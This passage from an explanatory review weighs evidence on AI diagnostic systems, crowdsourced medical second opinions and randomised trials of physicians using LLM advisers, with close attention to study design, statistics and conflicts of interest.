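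The physicians' 20 percent should be interpreted more cautiously. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but all 21 were generalists, and they worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, as The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out. Doctors would normally use such help with a difficult case. Microsoft evidently took this objection seriously, because in the version that *Science* published in October 2026, general physicians could use textbooks and the internet, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. They got about 36 percent right, compared with 83 percent for MAI-DxO.

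The system therefore went from being four times as accurate as the doctors to a little over twice as accurate. The two groups of doctors may have differed in other ways, so reference materials may not explain the whole change. A lead of 47 points is still very large, and access to a search engine is unlikely to close it. But the doctors were still generalists working alone on cases that a hospital would pass to specialists. The result shows that the system is more accurate than a general physician working alone on these cases, but not how it compares with a team of specialists.

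One case from the *Science* paper, retold by 字母榜 in a column on the Chinese site DoNews, shows what the panel can add. A patient had fallen repeatedly over several months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that loosened and fell out. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet that included little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck with an early idea, much as doctors do.

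Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO on scenarios drawn from a large database of emergency admissions. The system scored 80 percent and again outperformed physicians, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). This makes it less likely that its success depends on the peculiar style of the *New England Journal*'s cases.

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues scored current LLMs on several stages of clinical reasoning. HealthDay (2026) reported that the models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way. The weaker result is relevant to diagnostic platforms because they sell such lists.

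This can be true even though o1-preview did well with little information in the emergency study, because a model's early list can fall short of an ideal one and still be better than the list a busy doctor would write. In *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates even thought such models were most useful early in a patient's care.

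### Whether a doctor still improves a strong model

Zöller and colleagues argued in 2025 that some faults of LLMs might be inherent, so that better designs and more data would not remove them. Accuracy, at least, has improved quickly since GPT-4. In Microsoft's test, o3 solved 79 percent of cases and GPT-4o solved 49 percent. It is still unclear how much a doctor can add to models at this level.

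Total scores don't show how often physicians are right when the system is wrong. If MAI-DxO is right in 83 of 100 cases and a physician in 36, the physician might be right in all 17 of the cases the system misses or in none of them. The 2025 study gives some basis for a guess. Its physicians were right in 51 percent of all cases, but in only about 30 percent of those the best model missed. If the accuracy of the physicians in Microsoft's test fell in the same proportion, they would be right in about 21 percent of the system's misses, or roughly 4 cases in 100.

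Capturing those four cases would be difficult. On the same assumptions, the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 51 cases, so a merging rule would have to choose the physician's diagnosis in 4 disagreements and the system's in the other 51. For the best model in the 2025 study, the equivalent numbers were 10 and 25. This fits another finding by Zöller and colleagues, that adding physicians helped the weakest models most and the strongest least.

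This is a rough estimate for one generalist. Several doctors, or one specialist in the right field, would correctly diagnose more of the cases the model missed. To settle the matter, researchers would need to repeat the overlap analysis with doctors and a 2026 model answering the same cases, and record who was right in each. Until then, the claim that mixed groups are the most accurate is supported only for the models of 2023 and 2024.

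### What written cases leave out

Vignettes are good for comparing methods because a group and its members can answer the same cases, so a difference in their accuracy can't come from one side having easier patients. But the size of that difference depends on how many cases the doctors get wrong on their own. If doctors diagnose 95 percent of ordinary patients correctly, pooling their opinions can't add more than five percentage points, however much it helped on vignettes that half of them missed.

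Ordinary patients are scarce in all of these tests. Human Dx's editors may leave out very difficult and rare cases as well as routine ones, as Zöller and colleagues acknowledge. The *New England Journal* chooses puzzling cases. A few of Microsoft's 304 cases have familiar diagnoses, such as pneumonia from Covid-19, but another was low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormone-producing tumour. Every case in both collections has a disease to find, while many people who visit a general practitioner have no condition that needs a diagnosis.

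Test sets in which a rare disease is overrepresented can hide false alarms. For example, a tool might recognise a rare disease in 90 percent of patients who have it and wrongly suggest it in 2 percent of those who don't. If half the patients in the test cases have the disease, about 98 percent of the tool's warnings are right. In a clinic where one patient in 1,000 has it, only about 4 percent of the same tool's warnings are right, and the other 96 percent could lead to needless tests. A system that has learned to suspect scurvy might therefore help a patient who has it but raise false alarms for others with sore gums.

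Microsoft's interview format includes some of the diagnostic work that an ordinary vignette leaves out, namely choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. But its gatekeeper returns biopsy results at once and answers in clear clinical language, whereas real patients may forget symptoms or hide how much they drink. The emergency charts in the Harvard-led study came from real patients, but a doctor or nurse had written them, and what goes into a chart already reflects someone's idea of what is wrong.

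Another risk of testing AI on published cases is that the answers may be in the model's training data. Nori and colleagues therefore kept their 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, out of the system's development, as many were published after the models finished training. Cases published too late for o3's training data may be in its successors', so each new model needs to be tested on new cases. Human Dx keeps most of its cases private, partly to keep them out of training data. This makes its collection more useful for testing models but harder for outsiders to inspect.

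## Crowd consultation tested on real referrals and patients

Groups on Human Dx did much better than individuals on vignettes, but Barnett and colleagues could not tell whether a more accurate list of diagnoses would have changed anyone's treatment. Two later studies in San Francisco came closer to answering this by giving the crowd real cases. The first used old referrals that a specialist had already answered. In the second, clinicians received the crowd's opinion on their own recent patients.

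### Advice on 35 referrals

For the referral study, Khoong and colleagues chose electronic consultations that primary care clinicians had sent between 2015 and 2017 to specialists in hormone disorders, gynaecology and neurology. One clinician asked how to investigate a 62-year-old with low potassium and a growth on an adrenal gland. Another asked about a 26-year-old with a weak left foot. The standard for each case was the one to six next steps recommended by both the specialist who had answered the original request and a second specialist who was a Human Dx user.

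The app received responses from 177 American physicians, with a median of seven per case. Three quarters worked in internal medicine, and 58 percent were still in training. The first three physicians to answer each case represented doctors working without specialist help, which gave 105 individual lists to compare with the crowd's 35.

The number of suggestions the markers checked depended on how many steps the specialists had agreed on. A single agreed step had to be among the first three suggestions to count. For two steps, the markers checked the first six, and they never checked beyond the tenth.

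| What the list contained | Crowd | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| All the agreed steps, at the very top | 20% | 22% |
| All the agreed steps, but not all at the top | 23% | 9% |
| Some of the agreed steps | 26% | 14% |
| None of the agreed steps | 31% | 55% |
| At least one potentially harmful step | 54% | 41% |

The main result, which combines the first three rows, is that 69 percent of the crowd's lists contained at least one agreed step, compared with 45 percent of the individuals' lists. The crowd did better in all three specialties. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.015), but the test treats all 140 lists as unrelated even though the individuals' answers also went into the crowd's lists.

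The crowd outperformed one doctor only in the second and third rows. As with diagnoses, a longer merged list has more chances to include a right answer. On the strictest measure, which required every agreed step to be at the top, the crowd did no better than one doctor. The merged list is useful to a clinician checking for something they might have forgotten, but it has no advantage over asking one colleague if they plan to order only the first item or two.

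### Why useful and harmful steps arrive together

Khoong and colleagues counted a step as potentially harmful if it involved an invasive test, more radiation than a plain X-ray, or starting or stopping a drug without good reason. They also counted any other step that two investigators thought could do at least moderate harm.

Some of the crowd's suggestions were alarming. For a 67-year-old with a worsening tremor in one hand, the specialists agreed on propranolol, a common tablet. The crowd's first three suggestions included deep brain stimulation, which is surgery to place electrodes in the brain. For a 40-year-old with a Bartholin cyst, a swelling near the opening of the vagina, the specialists agreed on warm baths, while the crowd's first three suggestions included cutting the cyst open to drain it. Other harmful steps were much milder. One was an electroencephalogram, a painless recording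 of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The 54 percent is therefore the share of lists with a step that a clinician ought to question. A far smaller share of patients would be seriously harmed, even if clinicians followed every list.

A merged list collects harmful steps in the same way as useful ones. Suppose two doctors suggest only propranolol for the patient with the tremor, and a third suggests only brain surgery. Two of the individual lists are useful and one is harmful. The merged list ranks propranolol first and surgery second, so it is both useful and harmful.

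This matters more for next steps than for diagnoses. One disease usually explains most of a patient's findings, so a doctor who settles on the first diagnosis in the list drops the rest. But a clinician can order a blood test, a scan and a biopsy on the same afternoon, and a cautious one facing an unfamiliar problem may well order all three.

The ranking filtered out some harmful suggestions. In 28 of the 35 cases (80 percent), at least one of the three individual doctors made a potentially harmful suggestion. This is close to the 79 percent expected if each doctor independently had a 41 percent chance of making one (1 − 0.59³). The crowd's lists pooled those three doctors' answers and usually several more, yet only 54 percent had a harmful step near the top. Many of the harmful suggestions evidently came from one doctor each and ranked low. A clinician would see fewer harmful suggestions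 in the merged list than in three colleagues' separate replies, but probably more than in a single reply.

The difference between 54 and 41 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The paper also gives two counts of the doctors who made harmful suggestions, 43 and 41, and the second would lower the individuals' figure to 39 percent. Thirty-five cases are too few to show how large the difference is, but the way merging works is a good reason to expect one.

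### The cases on which specialists disagreed

The researchers favoured requests that the first specialist had answered clearly, then dropped the 17 cases without a shared recommendation. The remaining cases therefore covered the more settled part of specialist practice.

The two specialists may have disagreed because several steps were reasonable, in which case a crowd could have helped by showing the options, or because the case was hard, in which case the crowd could have been badly wrong. The study can't show which explanation applies to these cases, and doctors probably want a second opinion most on them. If all 17 had counted as failures, the crowd would have scored 46 percent instead of 69, and individuals about 30 percent instead of 45. The crowd would still have scored higher, but the service would have looked less attractive.

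The study also had no third specialist to compare with the crowd. Two specialists agreed on a recommendation in only 67 percent of the candidate cases, so even an expert cannot be expected to match the standard every time. If another endocrinologist, gynaecologist and neurologist had answered the same 35 cases, their score would have shown whether the crowd's 69 percent was close to what a specialist achieves or far below it.

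### A trial with clinicians' own patients

The second study, the 2018 trial with 28 primary care clinicians, tested the effect of giving the crowd's opinion to the clinician treating the patient. Doctors working as scribes read the clinicians' notes and picked out visits where the diagnosis might be in doubt, for example because of a new symptom or a referral for help with the diagnosis. They entered a summary of each case on Human Dx, where at least five of the clinicians' peers, American internists or family doctors, responded. The trial did not require responses from specialists.

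Khoong and colleagues randomised cases instead of clinicians, so each clinician saw the crowd's opinion for about half of their cases. Clinicians first rated how difficult and uncertain each case was. They then rated their confidence in the diagnosis, without the crowd's opinion in the 255 control cases and after reading it in the other 254.

Clinicians were moderately or very confident in 46 percent of control cases and 54 percent of cases with the crowd's opinion. After allowing for some clinicians being more confident than others, the odds of being confident (confident cases divided by other cases) were 1.46 times as high with the crowd's opinion (95 percent confidence interval 0.999 to 2.12, where 1 means no difference). The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0504), which does not prove that there was no effect. The crowd's opinion probably raised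 confidence a little, but the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a doubling of the odds.

An analysis that adjusted for the clinicians' training and experience, and for how difficult and uncertain they found each case, gave a ratio of 1.53, with an interval from 1.01 to 2.32. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance. The adjustment makes the result statistically significant, but the evidence is not much stronger than it was without it.

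The effect looked larger in the quarter of cases that clinicians found most uncertain. They were confident in 6 of 65 such cases without the crowd's opinion and in 14 of 62 with it (odds ratio 2.87, interval 1.02 to 8.13). In the less uncertain cases, confidence rose from 58 to 64 percent. Doctors plausibly gain most from advice when they are unsure, but the subgroup result rests on 20 confident answers, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a difference this large between the two subgroups would arise by chance about one time in seven.

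### What changed between the plan and the trial

Fontil and colleagues had published the trial's protocol in 2019, so it is possible to see what the researchers meant to do.

| | Planned | Done or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 33 | 28 |
| Cases | 660 | 509 |
| When the crowd's opinion reached the clinician | 60 to 80 hours after the visit | Median of 12 days before the clinician read it |
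| What counted as low confidence | "Not at all" | "Not at all" or "somewhat" |
| Time to diagnosis | Secondary outcome | Not reported |
| Accuracy, tests ordered, unexpected visits | Exploratory outcomes | Not reported |

The delay probably reduced the benefit of the crowd's advice the most, because the advice arrived after the first test results rather than while the clinician was still deciding what to do. By then the obvious cases may have resolved, leaving the crowd less to add, so the trial may underestimate what a fast service could do. In control cases, clinicians answered the questionnaire after a median of 11 days, so the two groups were at least comparable.

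Moving the cut-off for low confidence was sensible, because clinicians chose "not at all" in fewer than 10 percent of cases. But Fontil and colleagues moved it after seeing how rarely clinicians chose that answer, and the result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that a different cut-off could have put it on either side. The planned sample was also too small. They had calculated that 660 cases would reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but the difference was 8.

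The missing outcomes are a greater loss. Two investigators were to read each patient's record six months later to find the final diagnosis and count related tests and unplanned visits. Khoong and colleagues explain that the trial was too small and its follow-up too short to study clinical outcomes. Even rough figures would have been worth publishing, because they would have helped the next team estimate how large a trial it needs.

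The researchers received a Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation grant through Human Dx, and Nundy, a co-author, worked at Human Dx while the team designed the trial. These ties don't justify dismissing the result, which the researchers reported as a near miss.

### Whether more confidence is a benefit

It was reasonable to measure doctors' confidence first because unsure doctors order more tests. In earlier work, clinicians had told the researchers that agreement from peers reassured them that they could skip an extensive workup. The crowd could also plausibly change a doctor's confidence within weeks, while the time to a diagnosis depends on laboratories and the availability of appointments.

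But a doctor who is wrong needs to become less confident. Suppose a clinician has the right diagnosis in 60 of 100 cases, and reading the crowd's opinion makes them confident in 8 more cases than before. If they are right in all 8, the patients may avoid needless tests. If they are right in those cases only as often as usual, they are now sure of the wrong diagnosis for about 3 of the 8 patients and may stop looking for the right one. The trial's result fits both possibilities equally well.

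Measuring average confidence could also hide a benefit. An ideal second opinion would make doctors more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. These changes might cancel out, and a trial like this one would then show no effect.

A crowd's opinion can affect patients by changing their clinicians' plans. After reading it, clinicians said that it had changed their plan in 18 percent of cases and influenced their thinking in 33 percent, rising to 52 percent in the most uncertain cases. These figures are high for advice that arrived 12 days late and suggest that doctors take such lists seriously, but they don't show that the new plans were better. A changed plan might include a blood test that the clinician had forgotten or a scan that the patient didn't need, and the referral study found both kinds of suggestion on the crowd's lists.

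### CrowdMed and its paying patients

On CrowdMed, patients pay a small fee, describe their own illness and upload test results, and anyone may sign up to solve the case. The solvers discuss it with the patient and can see one another's suggestions, so their answers are not independent. They then bet points on the diagnoses they think are correct, and an algorithm uses the bets to rank the diagnoses by popularity.

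Meyer, Longhurst and Singh (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Diagnosis for Patients With Undiagnosed Illnesses*, analysed the 397 cases that CrowdMed completed between May 2013 and April 2015. The typical patient had been ill for 2.6 years, seen five physicians and run up $10,000 in medical bills. Of the 357 active solvers, 208 worked or studied in the medical industry, but only 36 were physicians and 56 were medical students. CrowdMed supplied the data and explained its process, but it did not pay for the evaluation or influence the conclusions. American government agencies, mainly the Department of Veterans Affairs, supported the researchers.

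About 60 percent of patients said CrowdMed gave them insights that led them closer to a correct diagnosis, and 51 percent were likely to recommend it to a friend. Only 92 people answered a question about costs, and more than half of them expected to spend less on their illness.

Nobody checked whether any of the diagnoses were right. Patients who say the crowd brought them closer to the correct diagnosis usually don't know what that diagnosis is, so their answers reflect hope and satisfaction as much as accuracy. The most common top suggestions included chronic fatigue syndrome and irritable bowel syndrome, which no single test can confirm. After years without an explanation, a plausible name for the illness may feel like progress even when it is wrong. CrowdMed also wrote the survey for its own business purposes. The results are best read as evidence that many customers valued the service.

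Juusola, Quisel and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of an Online Crowdsourcing Diagnostic Tool on Health Care Utilization*, tried to use insurance claims instead of patients' impressions. CrowdMed paid for the study and hired Evidation Health, a company that specialises in demonstrating the value of digital health products. Three of the four authors worked for Evidation Health, and the fourth was its consultant.

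Of 546 eligible patients, 45 completed the survey, and the researchers could assemble adequate claims data for 13. Those 13 people averaged 1.07 visits a month to doctors and other providers in the year before CrowdMed closed their case and 0.65 afterwards. Their monthly medical charges fell from about $720 to $517.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to the same people without CrowdMed. People tend to look for unusual help when they feel worst and are seeing doctors most often. Many would have fewer appointments some months later whatever they did, an effect called regression to the mean. Some might also have found a diagnosis through their own doctors or stopped looking for one.

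Juusola and colleagues considered whether patients had joined CrowdMed when their visits were at a peak. They reasoned that visits would then have fallen while the case was still open, but visits rose. This is weak reassurance, because solvers often ask patients to get new tests. Appointments for those tests could easily have hidden a natural decline, and visits would have dropped once the case closed and the requests stopped. Visits were also lower afterwards than before patients joined (0.65 a month against 0.99), so the extra tests cannot be the whole explanation, but this comparison does not account for patients who would have improved or given up anyway.

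One detail of the study also counts slightly against CrowdMed's preferred explanation, that better diagnoses caused the fall in visits. If they had, the fall should have been clearest among the patients who felt helped. Nine of the 13 patients said the service had brought them closer to a diagnosis or cure and four said it had not, but the fall did not differ significantly between the two groups. The groups are too small for this to prove much.

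### Waiting for volunteers

Speed varies enormously between platforms, partly because they measure different things.

| Platform | Who answers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Human Dx in the 2018 trial | At least five internists or family doctors | 12 days from the visit until the clinician read the merged list |
| CrowdMed | Anyone who signs up | Case open for 60 days |
| Medscape Consult | Any physician | 1.5 hours to the first reply |
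| Prisma | Mostly hospital specialists | 76 minutes to the first reply |

Medscape Consult is a free forum where physicians post cases and others comment, but it does not combine their answers. *From second to hundredth opinion in medicine* (Muse, Godino and colleagues, 2018) reports 7,834 cases and 109,512 responses from doctors in 171 countries over almost two years. Prisma is a Dutch platform where general practitioners put anonymous questions to teams of specialists, who discuss them in writing. *Evaluation of the First Year(s) of Physicians Collaboration* (Sanavro, van der Worp and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 35 of 3,674 questions went unanswered in Prisma's first two years.

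A first reply is much easier to get than a merged opinion, which requires five people to respond. In the Human Dx trial, the slowest step with a reported time was getting the responses back. This often took more than five days after the scribe entered the case, although the protocol allowed 24 to 36 hours. Part of that time was spent matching synonyms by hand before the list could be sent.

Each of the trial's 28 clinicians had about 18 cases, so at five responses per case, each needed roughly 90 answers within five months. If doctors sustained a crowd consultation service by helping one another, each would have to answer at least five questions for every one they asked. On Medscape Consult, however, 62 percent of responders answered only once, while one person wrote 1,748 responses. About 7 percent of cases got no reply. These figures support the doubts that Mehrotra and Desai had about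 Human Dx in 2017, though they also show that a large enough community can answer quickly while depending on a small core of frequent responders.

Prisma's specialists were unpaid, so its organisers rationed questions by limiting the number of general practitioners who could join. CrowdMed lets patients offer solvers money. The typical offer was $100, but most solvers earned nothing. Health systems that want a dependable service will probably have to pay the doctors who answer. They could also let a machine-learning model give the first opinion, which would prevent delays but not harmful suggestions.

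### Later trials and the missing patient outcomes

Only one later randomised trial of a group platform seems to exist, and it tested Prisma. In *Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals*, Sanavro, van der Worp and colleagues (2025) gave 60 Dutch practices access in four waves between September 2021 and December 2022. They randomised the order in which practices joined and used those still waiting as the comparison.

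The trial covered 4,928 referrals to orthopaedic surgeons, mostly for painful knees, hips and shoulders. A referral counted as appropriate if the patient needed more than one consultation, further tests beyond a same-day X-ray, or a planned procedure. Of the referrals from practices with access, 67.3 percent were appropriate, compared with 62.9 percent of those from practices without it (odds ratio 1.22, interval 1.01 to 1.46).

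It is doubtful whether Prisma caused this improvement. Only 106 of the 262 general practitioners started using it. When the researchers counted a practice as having Prisma only after someone there had opened a case on it, the difference shrank to 2.2 points and was no longer significant. If the platform had caused the improvement, the effect should have been larger among its users. Sanavro and colleagues plausibly suggest that practices that already referred well were less interested in joining, but they are reluctant to draw firm conclusions.

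The measure also leaves out patients who never reached the hospital. If a specialist on Prisma wrongly advised a general practitioner not to refer someone who needed surgery, that patient would be missing from the data, and the share of appropriate referrals might even rise. In 2022 the researchers said the trial would examine patient outcomes as well as referrals, but the 2025 report gives no measure of pain, function or health.

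No trial of a crowd or group platform through 2026 appears to have measured whether patients got better. The two San Francisco studies, the CrowdMed studies and the Prisma trial did not. It is therefore unknown whether crowd consultation improves patients' health, or whether the potentially harmful suggestions on its lists have ever hurt anyone.

Research on ordinary e-consults, in which one specialist answers one clinician, has gone a little further, but most of it also doesn't follow patients beyond the referral decision. *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 studies and found better access to hospital care and fewer referrals, though the evidence was of low quality. The Dutch *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* (2026) analysed 2,183 e-consults and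 counted the referrals avoided or added.

A few studies followed patients. According to *Cost-Effectiveness of a New Outpatient Pulmonology Care Model*, a randomised trial of cardiology e-consults by Olayiwola and colleagues found fewer emergency department admissions in the e-consult group. *Advanced electronic consultation between primary care and cardiology* (2025) followed 195 patients whom cardiologists had discharged without seeing them. Over an average of 19 months, two were hospitalised with heart or circulation problems and none died of them. These results are encouraging, but the cardiologists had selected these patients as safe to discharge.

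The most ambitious example is K-CHAMP, a trial with 1,596 kidney patients at 101 practices in Pittsburgh. *Effect of a Population Health Management Intervention on Medication Therapy Problems* defines the main outcome as the time until a patient's kidneys failed or lost at least 40 percent of their filtering capacity. *Electronic Health Record Population Health Management for Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes a package that combined e-consults with pharmacists' reviews and patient education, so the trial could not isolate the effect of the specialists' advice. It does show that researchers can measure the health of patients whose doctors receive remote advice, if they recruit far more than 28 clinicians and follow the patients for years.

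## Randomised experiments that give doctors an AI adviser

An LLM can give a second opinion in seconds, without waiting for volunteers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether access to one improves doctors' diagnoses. In late 2023 they randomly split 50 American physicians into two groups. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and one could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4.

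Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Markers who did not know each physician's group scored the whole answer.

Physicians' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). When a researcher gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92 percent. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it (interval 2 to 30).

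GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the puzzle still matters because a stronger model helps only if its advice changes what the doctor decides. The physicians may have ignored good advice or asked for it badly, or the scoring may have overstated the quality of the advice.

### Whether doctors ignore the advice

All 22 physicians whose chat logs survived had used GPT-4, but they were free to use it as little as they liked, so some may have glanced at its response and kept their original answer.

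In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed fifty physicians a video of an actor playing a retired, overweight patient who had felt tired and breathless after a morning walk but now felt fine. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment, got advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. For the first two questions, the advice was a text that GPT-4 had written beforehand. For the other two, the physicians chatted with GPT-4.

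Only 12 percent began with the right first step, a full dose of aspirin and a trip to the emergency department. Most chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26 percent asked the patient to come back in a week.

The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see a white man and half to see a Black woman, with both patients reading the same script. With the advice, accuracy across the four questions rose from 47 to 65 percent for the man and from 63 to 80 percent for the woman. This was a gain of about 0.7 of a correct answer in both groups, so the difference between them stayed about the same. That difference was a surprise, since an earlier experiment with the same videos had not found physicians more accurate with the Black woman.

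This is mildly reassuring about bias, but with 25 physicians in each group and a single case, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Race and sex also changed together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

The 18-point rise is weaker evidence that AI advice improves accuracy, because every physician received the advice and some might have corrected themselves on a second look even without it. They also knew that the study was about AI's influence on them, and a researcher was watching. GPT-4 also had an easier task, because it received a summary that stated the abnormality on the heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot it in an image. Goh and colleagues argue that this difference would not have changed the patient's risk category.

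Even so, the physicians were willing to change their minds when the advice appeared next to the question. This helps only when the advice is right. When the researchers tried the case again on the May 2024 version of ChatGPT, it sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have reinforced the mistake that 62 percent of the physicians had originally made.

### Prompting and training

In the 2024 trial, the researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds before testing it alone. The physicians received no training, and 9 of the 25 with access had used an LLM once or never. Access appeared to raise scores by 5 points among physicians who used LLMs more than monthly and not at all among the others, but the intervals are wide (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7), so this difference could easily be due to chance.

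In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) removed most of the need for doctors to write prompts. They gave 70 clinicians the same cases and scoring system, along with a version of GPT-4 that already had detailed instructions. The clinician pasted in the case, and the system produced its own analysis, compared it with the clinician's and criticised both.

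Clinicians averaged 85 percent when they saw the model's analysis first and 82 percent when they answered alone first, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources only. The model alone averaged 87 percent. Its median was close to GPT-4's in the earlier trial, so a more accurate model probably does not explain the clinicians' better scores.

The 75 percent baseline comes from the answers the second group gave before seeing the AI, so that group's rise to 82 percent includes any gain they would have made from a second look alone. Comparing the baseline with the 85 percent is fairer because the two figures come from different clinicians, assigned at random, although the second group knew they would get another try. The clinicians in this trial were also more used to AI than those in the earlier one, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement.

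The two trials also conflict less than they appear to. The 2024 result is compatible with a true gain of up to 8 points, and the second group in the later trial gained 6.8 points. GPT-4 may have helped a little in both trials, and the first may have been too small to detect the gain.

A trial in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found a much larger gain that chance cannot plausibly explain. The doctors had first taken a 20-hour course that covered how to recognise the model's mistakes, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. The researchers then randomised 60 physicians, 58 of whom finished, to conventional resources with or without GPT-4o. Each had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

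Physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4 percent on average and those without it scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians with GPT-4o. But physicians outperformed the model in 31 percent of cases, and Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said the model seemed to have missed warning signs and context in those cases.

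Because both groups took the course, the trial shows only what access to GPT-4o does for trained doctors. The researchers take the result as evidence that doctors need AI training. They may be right, but finding out what the training adds would have required another group with GPT-4o and no course.

A trial of 249 primary care physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands suggests that doctors can benefit from an AI adviser without a long training course. Syfrah (2026), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists access to GPT-4o as the trial's only intervention. *How Large Language Models Can Affect Clinical Reasoning* reports that access raised diagnostic scores by 15.1 points in Kenya and 7.9 in Indonesia. In the Netherlands the gain was 1.4 points (interval −1.6 to 4.4).

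The comparison group in that trial had no online resources, so some of the Kenyan doctors' gain may come from having any reference to consult. This makes the Dutch result more striking, since Dutch doctors with GPT-4o were barely better at diagnosis than colleagues working from memory. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, an earlier paper on the trial, links heavier use of the model to larger gains, but doctors chose how much to use it, and the more capable ones may have used it more.

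### A scoring system that rewards full answers

The two American trials of GPT-4 scored each case out of 19 points. Three plausible diagnoses earn one point each, and the findings for and against them earn up to 12 more. The final diagnosis and the next steps earn up to two points each.

The scoring can rank a physician who gets the diagnosis wrong above one who gets it right, though most patients would prefer the latter. A physician who lists three plausible diagnoses, picks the right one and orders the right tests, but writes down only half of the relevant findings, scores 13 out of 19, or 68 percent. One who writes down every finding but picks a completely wrong final diagnosis scores 17, or 89 percent.

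GPT-4's lead of 16 percentage points in the 2024 trial equals about three scoring points per case, so fuller lists of findings could account for all of it. A model can produce such lists easily, while a physician with one hour for six cases may leave out findings that seem obvious. The same scoring could also hide a benefit to the physicians who used the model. Their odds of reaching a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times those of the other group, though the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) is consistent with no effect.

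In Everett and colleagues' results, the benefit went beyond longer lists. They separately scored the final diagnosis and next steps, the four points most likely to affect a patient. Among clinicians who first answered alone, this part of the score rose by 14.9 percentage points after they saw the AI's analysis, about twice the rise in their overall score. It improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12.

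In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and had to ask for the findings themselves. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed suggestions. The study scored only the diagnoses. The doctors' first three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. Their first diagnosis was correct in 57 percent with the assistant and 47.8 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

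These doctors could not look anything up in either condition, so the result doesn't show that the assistant is better than a search engine. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Certified software that saved time

A tool designed for doctors might do better than a general product like ChatGPT. One such tool, Prof. Valmed, is an LLM that looks up medical sources before answering. In March 2025 it received the CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it for medical use in the European Union.

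The ALLIANCE trial recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and randomised half to use Prof. Valmed, a retrieval-augmented large language model (LLM). The other half could use anything except LLMs, according to the trial's registration, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted a preprint on the trial on medRxiv at the end of August 2026. In September, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported that the software had made doctors faster but no more accurate.

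Every physician worked through three written cases from published reports. One described a 61-year-old man with ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. The correct diagnosis was Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammation of the eyes and inner ears. The other two patients had dermatomyositis, which inflames the muscles and skin, and familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease.

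Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports physicians' results from answering first without help and again after using their assigned resources.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
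| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The difference in top-3 accuracy favoured the software but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), while the difference in time is much too large to be due to chance.

Accuracy rose by half among physicians who used Prof. Valmed, but physicians with ordinary resources improved just as much. Without this second group, the trial would have looked like a success for the software. This is a good reason to be wary of the before-and-after gains in the chest-pain study and in one group of Everett and colleagues' trial.

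In ALLIANCE, Prof. Valmed working alone put the correct diagnosis first in 33.3 percent of attempts, the same as the physicians who used it and no better than physicians with a search engine. This differs from the 2024 result, in which physicians failed to benefit from a much better adviser. Exploratory analyses also suggested that physicians often followed wrong advice and seldom rejected correct advice, which is more evidence against the idea that doctors ignore these tools.

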